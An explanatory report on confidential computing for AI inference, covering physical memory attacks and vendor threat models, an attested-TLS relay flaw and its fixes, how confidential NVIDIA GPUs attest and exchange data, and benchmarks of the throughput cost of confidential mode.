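In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail, citing its threat model. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack that requires access to the motherboard. Intel also treated TEE.fail as out of scope. Intel had said earlier, in response to WireTap, a related attack on SGX, that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

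Vendors sometimes fix physical attacks even when they consider them outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for one such attack. AMD also assigned the fix a bit in the attestation report's platform information, so a customer can check for it. AMD could solve that problem in firmware, but adding random-looking ciphertext and freshness checks would require changes to the memory encryption hardware.

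De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, whose technicians and contractors can open the server racks. Someone could also fit an interposer while a server is in transit, or law enforcement could compel an operator to give access. The attacker needs brief physical access only once, and after that the attack runs entirely in software.

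For a customer, the researchers have the better argument, even though the vendors did publish these limits. A confidential VM still gives real protection against a criminal who has taken over the hypervisor remotely. But for protection against the operator itself, the customer has to trust the operator to control who enters its building, and customers buy confidential VMs partly to avoid that kind of trust.

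Attackers may not need to enter the data centre. They can buy a server, attack it at home and present it to the customer as part of a reputable cloud, because an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, adds a second certificate, in which the organisation that runs a server signs the chip's unique identifier. The customer compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, and a report from the attacker's own server will not match. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX.

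Intel has developed something similar, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, which lets an owner vouch for its Intel machines. AMD's provider-specific signing key also ties a report to a particular cloud company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, which may require members to witness a machine in person. All of these can expose a server that doesn't belong to the provider, but they don't help if the attacker works in the provider's data centre, a case that Sakurai explicitly excludes.

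### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Users of an AI service need to link the attestation report to the encrypted connection that carries their prompts. That connection normally uses TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. Attested TLS adds the report to this protocol, and many designs send it during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues found in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that a report sent this way can come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection.

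In a common version, the report includes the client's nonce and the server's temporary public key. Suppose an attacker has obtained the matching private key and can intercept the client's connection. The attacker opens a second connection to the real confidential VM and forwards the client's nonce. The VM returns a genuine report, which the attacker passes to the client. The attacker then uses the stolen private key to finish the client's handshake and can read the prompts.

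Neither the nonce nor the public key stops the attacker, who can forward the nonce and has the matching private key. The report needs to include something that depends on the secret shared by the two ends of one connection, because the attacker's separate connections to the client and the VM have different secrets. Sardar and colleagues used an automated prover to examine seven ways of tying the report to the handshake and found all of them insecure.

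Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, as affected on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* also names Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Products from Privasys had the same problem. Cocos AI later disclosed a simpler and more serious mistake in its software, which could accept an SEV-SNP report whose nonce and key field was empty.

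Sources disagree about how hard the relay is to carry out. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says an attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel attack to get the temporary key. Sardar and colleagues say physical access isn't necessary, because the guest might generate a predictable key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for instance, could return poor random numbers while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this exposed a particular attested TLS product. An attacker who can take a key from a guest's memory could perhaps take the prompts too. But where many machines run identical software, one compromised machine can also endanger users who meant to connect to another.

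Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when it can include a value derived from the connection's shared secret. The client computes the same value and rejects the report if the two differ. The consortium archived its proof of concept in July 2026, and Privasys switched to this method on 4 September. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable in September. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) reported that the problem in Contrast affected only versions before 1.16.0.

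*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, a system for services whose owners don't want to change their TLS software. It attests that the server's key material for the current connection came from inside the protected machine. The client holds back its traffic until it verifies this, and the connection then continues as ordinary TLS. The paper reports tests on confidential VMs with Hygon processors and lists AI inference as a use.

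*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, published by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the flaw affects one way of using attestation and recommends checking the machine before giving it any secrets. The key exchange described earlier does this. An attacker who relayed that exchange would get only an encrypted model key and could not read it without the guest's private key. A chat service also has to protect a continuing stream of prompts, so it still needs a sound link between the report and each user's connection.

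## Why do confidential GPU deployments rest on these virtual machines, and what do they cost?

Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), but the protections described so far cover only the CPU and its memory. On an ordinary server, the host can read a GPU's memory and change its settings. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this mode works only alongside a confidential VM, protected by a technology such as SEV-SNP or TDX.

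Confidential GPU deployments use these virtual machines partly because the software a GPU depends on needs a full operating system, which an SGX enclave does not have. A driver in the operating system sets up the GPU, an AI framework breaks the model's calculations into small GPU programs called kernels, and a loader copies the weights from disk.

The other reason is that the guest controls the GPU. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, the driver inside the guest and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive all the keys that protect their later traffic. The GPU accepts commands from whoever holds these keys, so an attacker who takes over the guest also controls the GPU. Attacks on the CPU side can therefore compromise the GPU too. For example, a host that uses RMPocalypse to read a guest's memory can find the GPU's keys there.

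### From a prompt to an H100 and back

GPUs normally fetch data by direct memory access (DMA), reading the server's memory without going through the CPU. Devices cannot access a confidential VM's private memory, so the guest and the GPU exchange data through a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that the host can also read.

Suppose a user sends a prompt to a chatbot on an H100. The prompt reaches the guest over an encrypted connection, and the guest decrypts it in private memory and converts it to a list of numbers, one per token. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the list with AES-GCM, a cipher that also produces an authentication tag, and writes the result to the bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks the tag and decrypts the list into protected GPU memory.

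The GPU then computes the next token from unencrypted data. A copy engine encrypts that token with a different key and puts it in the bounce buffer, and the driver checks and decrypts it inside the guest. This transfer repeats for every token of the answer. The guest turns the tokens back into text and sends them to the user over the encrypted connection. NVIDIA keeps the source code of its CUDA software closed, so Gu and colleagues inferred part of this account from the keys the software requested and the encryption functions it called.

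Each channel between the guest and the GPU has a counter for each direction, which goes up with every encrypted message. If the host replays an old message, its authentication tag no longer matches. This gives the channels the replay protection that main memory lacks.

The host can still learn something from the traffic. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the surrounding data readable, including pointers to the next command. A host could follow the GPU's activity and might change the pointers to reorder, repeat or skip commands. The leaks they confirmed reveal what the GPU is doing, but not prompt text or weight values. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

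### What protects data inside the GPU

The H100 keeps a customer's data in a compute protected region of its memory, and a firewall stops the host from reading it. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the entire 16-megabyte window that the host uses to reach these registers. The share of reads that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% in ordinary mode to 0.02% in confidential mode. The remaining 0.02% amounts to 1,042 fields, and NVIDIA has not published what they do.

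The H100 does not encrypt this memory, and published accounts differ on whether the next generation, Blackwell, does. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that Blackwell's B100 adds memory encryption, but they had no B100 to test. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe Blackwell's memory as fenced off but unencrypted. On a B300 in confidential mode, they measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed, which fits their description. But a test of memory access ran about 9% slower, so the measurements do not settle the question.

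Unencrypted memory is less of a risk in a GPU than it would be in a CPU. The H100's memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker has no socket in which to insert an interposer. The attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this kind of attack.

### Checking the GPU together with the CPU

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU. At startup the GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and it uses this key to sign reports. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then compares the measurements in the report with reference values from NVIDIA. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

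In the setup that Gu and colleagues describe, this verifier runs inside the guest, so the customer must first check the CPU's report to confirm that the guest is running a genuine verifier. An attacker who can forge that report can set up a fake guest that shows any GPU as having passed.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the CPU and GPU evidence to a service that holds the secrets outside the guest. On a server with TDX and an H200, another Hopper GPU, the basic check of both chips took 1.16 seconds on average, excluding network delay. The team had to skip any GPU measurements that their software did not recognise and, because their server was a pre-production model, Intel's final signature check. A full check may take longer, but a delay of a second or two when a machine starts is short compared with the time needed to load a large model.

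### How trusted device connections remove the bounce buffer

A newer standard, TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), lets a device operate inside the guest's protected boundary. The device presents certificates and measurements, and if the guest accepts the device, it can read and write the guest's private memory directly. Hardware at both ends of the connection encrypts the traffic, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt each transfer in software and copy it through shared memory.

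Intel's version is called TDX Connect, AMD's is SEV-TIO, and Arm's is device assignment. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) describes how Arm's Realm Management Monitor takes the device through the stages of TDISP. If someone changes the device's configuration afterwards, the device enters an error state. It can recover only through a reset, which also wipes any secrets in the device.

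Customers cannot yet rely on any of these. According to Intel (2026), TDX Connect needs a Xeon 6 processor with performance cores, an updated TDX module, a suitable operating system and a sixth-generation PCIe device that supports TDISP. Intel lists NVIDIA's Blackwell as a compatible platform, but in the same report Microsoft describes its work on TDX Connect for Azure as "in early development". Schambach and colleagues write that NVIDIA did not yet support TDX Connect or AMD's equivalent on its confidential GPUs. A confidential GPU rented in 2026 will therefore probably use a bounce buffer.

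Arm is further behind. According to Mordaunt, developers were still adding device assignment and basic host support for CCA to Linux in July 2026. Chips that support CCA are also scarce, which is why Sakurai used an emulator. For now, confidential GPUs are in practice attached to AMD or Intel servers.

### What a confidential H100 costs in capacity

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on a Google Cloud machine with one H100, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode. They sent ten requests a second to Mistral-7B and five a second to the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

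Mistral's output fell from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, a loss of 15.0%, and Qwen's fell from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%. The abstract gives the drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because those percentages are shares of the confidential throughput, not the ordinary throughput.

The published percentages are still useful, because they show how much extra hardware an operator would need:

confidential GPUs = ordinary GPUs × (ordinary throughput ÷ confidential throughput)

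If these results held for a whole service, a load that needs 100 ordinary GPUs would need about 118 confidential ones for Mistral and about 121 for Qwen.

The average wait for Mistral's first token rose from about 280 to 341 seconds. Such waits are too long for a chatbot and suggest that the test overloaded the server. In a separate test, which kept up to 100 requests in progress, the same setup completed only about 1.5 Mistral requests a second. The throughput figures therefore probably reflect a fully loaded server, which makes them useful for estimating capacity, but the waiting times are a poor guide to normal use.

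The separate test also showed that Qwen's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in ordinary mode. An operator who measured only a lightly loaded server could therefore underestimate how many GPUs confidential mode needs.

### Why the overhead varies so much

Chrapek and colleagues measured smaller losses on an H100, between 4.4% and 7.5% for Llama2 7B. They rented a GPU attached to an AMD processor from Azure and used a different model and different requests, so the gap between the two studies can't be attributed to any one difference. At the high end, Schambach and colleagues reported throughput overheads of 35% to 62.8% on the H200. Their figures for the delay between tokens suggest that they too divided the difference by the confidential throughput. If so, throughput actually fell by about 26% to 39%.

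In both studies, the overhead shrank as the GPU handled more requests together in a batch. Asad and Grunseid (2026) offer an explanation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. On a B200 under TDX, sending one kernel to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because confidential mode sends the command over an encrypted channel. The serving program vLLM sends about 185 such commands in each step, which generates one token for every request in the batch. At about 12 extra microseconds each, the commands add about 2.2 milliseconds to the step.

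The measured increase was very close to this. With eight requests in the batch, a step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and throughput fell by a third. If an ordinary step takes t milliseconds and confidential mode adds c, the share of throughput lost is

loss = c ÷ (t + c)

A larger batch makes t longer while c stays about the same. With a step of 20 milliseconds, the same 2.28 milliseconds would be an overhead of only about 10%.

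Software can also reduce c by recording a sequence of kernels and sending it as one command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. After further changes to SGLang, another serving program, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of under 1% in most single-GPU tests. The unmodified program had lost 34% to 39%, though with a different model.

Yin and Wang traced nearly all of the slowdown on their B300 to a different cause, the many small copies that vLLM made from the guest to the GPU. Each copy took about 1.4 milliseconds in confidential mode, 44 times as long as usual. The researchers ruled out the time spent sending kernels as the cause. The two teams used different GPUs and workloads, so both may be right about their own systems. They agree that the GPU calculates at almost full speed and that the extra time is spent communicating with the guest.

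vLLM normally hides the cost of copying by preparing the next step while the last results are still on their way. In confidential mode the copies have to wait for one another, so the attempt to overlap them wastes time. When Yin and Wang switched this feature off, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, against 4,522 on the ordinary machine.

The type of model also affects throughput. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its parts, which can lead to more small transfers. Yin and Wang recorded their largest throughput loss, 27.6%, on a mixture-of-experts model, and their smallest, 1.1%, on a service that received requests slowly enough to leave the GPU partly idle. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which may be why it lost more than Mistral on the H100, but Wang and colleagues did not trace the source of the loss.

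Faster GPUs can increase the relative loss, because the calculation takes less time while the transfers take about as long. The same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

Loading a model moves far more data than answering a prompt does. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load onto the B300 in confidential mode with the standard loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by sending parts of the model through several encrypted channels at once. Loading time matters to operators who add machines when demand rises, since a GPU that takes nearly five minutes to load its model won't be ready in time for a sudden peak.

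### When a model needs several GPUs

GPUs that share a model exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. On Hopper this link is not encrypted, so NVIDIA provided a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one customer the whole group of connected GPUs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so a cloud operator can divide eight connected GPUs among several customers.

Asad and Grunseid found that bulk transfers over the encrypted link were 10% to 18% slower. The effect on a service depends on how much data its GPUs exchange. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With eight GPUs, the loss reached 14% when answers were short, because the GPUs exchange most data while they process the prompt. Training, which requires constant data exchange, lost 10% to 13%.

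Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala, a vendor in this field, so both teams have an interest in showing that the overhead can be small. Their best results required engineers who knew which settings to change. A customer who runs standard software should probably expect performance losses closer to those on Google Cloud.

Sharing the connected GPUs also creates a gap in attestation. The host runs the program that divides them into groups and sets the routes between them. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can check each GPU but has no evidence about this program or the routes it sets.

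### Running the model on the CPU instead

A small model may not need a GPU. Recent Xeon processors have a matrix-calculation unit called AMX, and Chrapek and colleagues used it to run Llama2 entirely inside a TDX guest. On one processor, throughput was 5.5% to 10.7% lower than on the same hardware without virtualisation. TDX itself reduced throughput by 3% to 7% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. When they spread the model over two processors, the loss grew to between 12% and 24%, partly because the hardware encrypts all data passing between them.

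The confidential H100 was much faster than the CPU but cost more per hour. For small batches and short prompts, a million tokens cost up to twice as much on the GPU as on the CPU. The costs evened out at a batch size of 128, and with longer prompts the GPU became cheaper at smaller batch sizes. Confidential inference on a CPU therefore makes most sense for a small model with light traffic, such as one used in an internal tool that handles a few sensitive documents at a time.

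### What customers can rent

According to Chrapek and colleagues, Azure and Google Cloud were the only providers with confidential H100s in production in 2025. Google's a3-highgpu-1g machines pair a single H100 with TDX, while Azure's NCCads_H100_v5 machines use AMD processors. Azure's general-purpose TDX machines became generally available in February 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026). An earlier post, *Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs momentum* (2025), promotes the AMX unit in these machines for confidential AI.

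Targon combines these parts to run confidential VMs on hardware owned by independent providers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes how Targon sets up and unlocks each VM. Targon copies a standard Ubuntu image with NVIDIA's drivers installed and encrypts the copy with a new random key. It then calculates the TDX measurement the VM should produce and stores both the measurement and the key in Intel's key broker. The provider receives the encrypted image and a script that starts the GPUs in Protected PCIe mode. The broker releases the key only if the VM passes attestation, so a provider who changes the measured startup software can't decrypt the disk.

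Targon's providers control their own servers, so they have the physical access that the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks require. A service like this relies more on the CPU's resistance to physical attack than one hosted in a large cloud company's guarded data centre.

Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential VM and read its data, even when the host is locked out. The hardware doesn't prevent this, because the command runs as part of the guest. EnclaveX therefore measures the AI application separately and gives it the decryption keys only after a second attestation. It also disables the guest kernel's functions for copying out a program's memory. The extra check took about 15 milliseconds on average and had no measurable effect on the model's speed.
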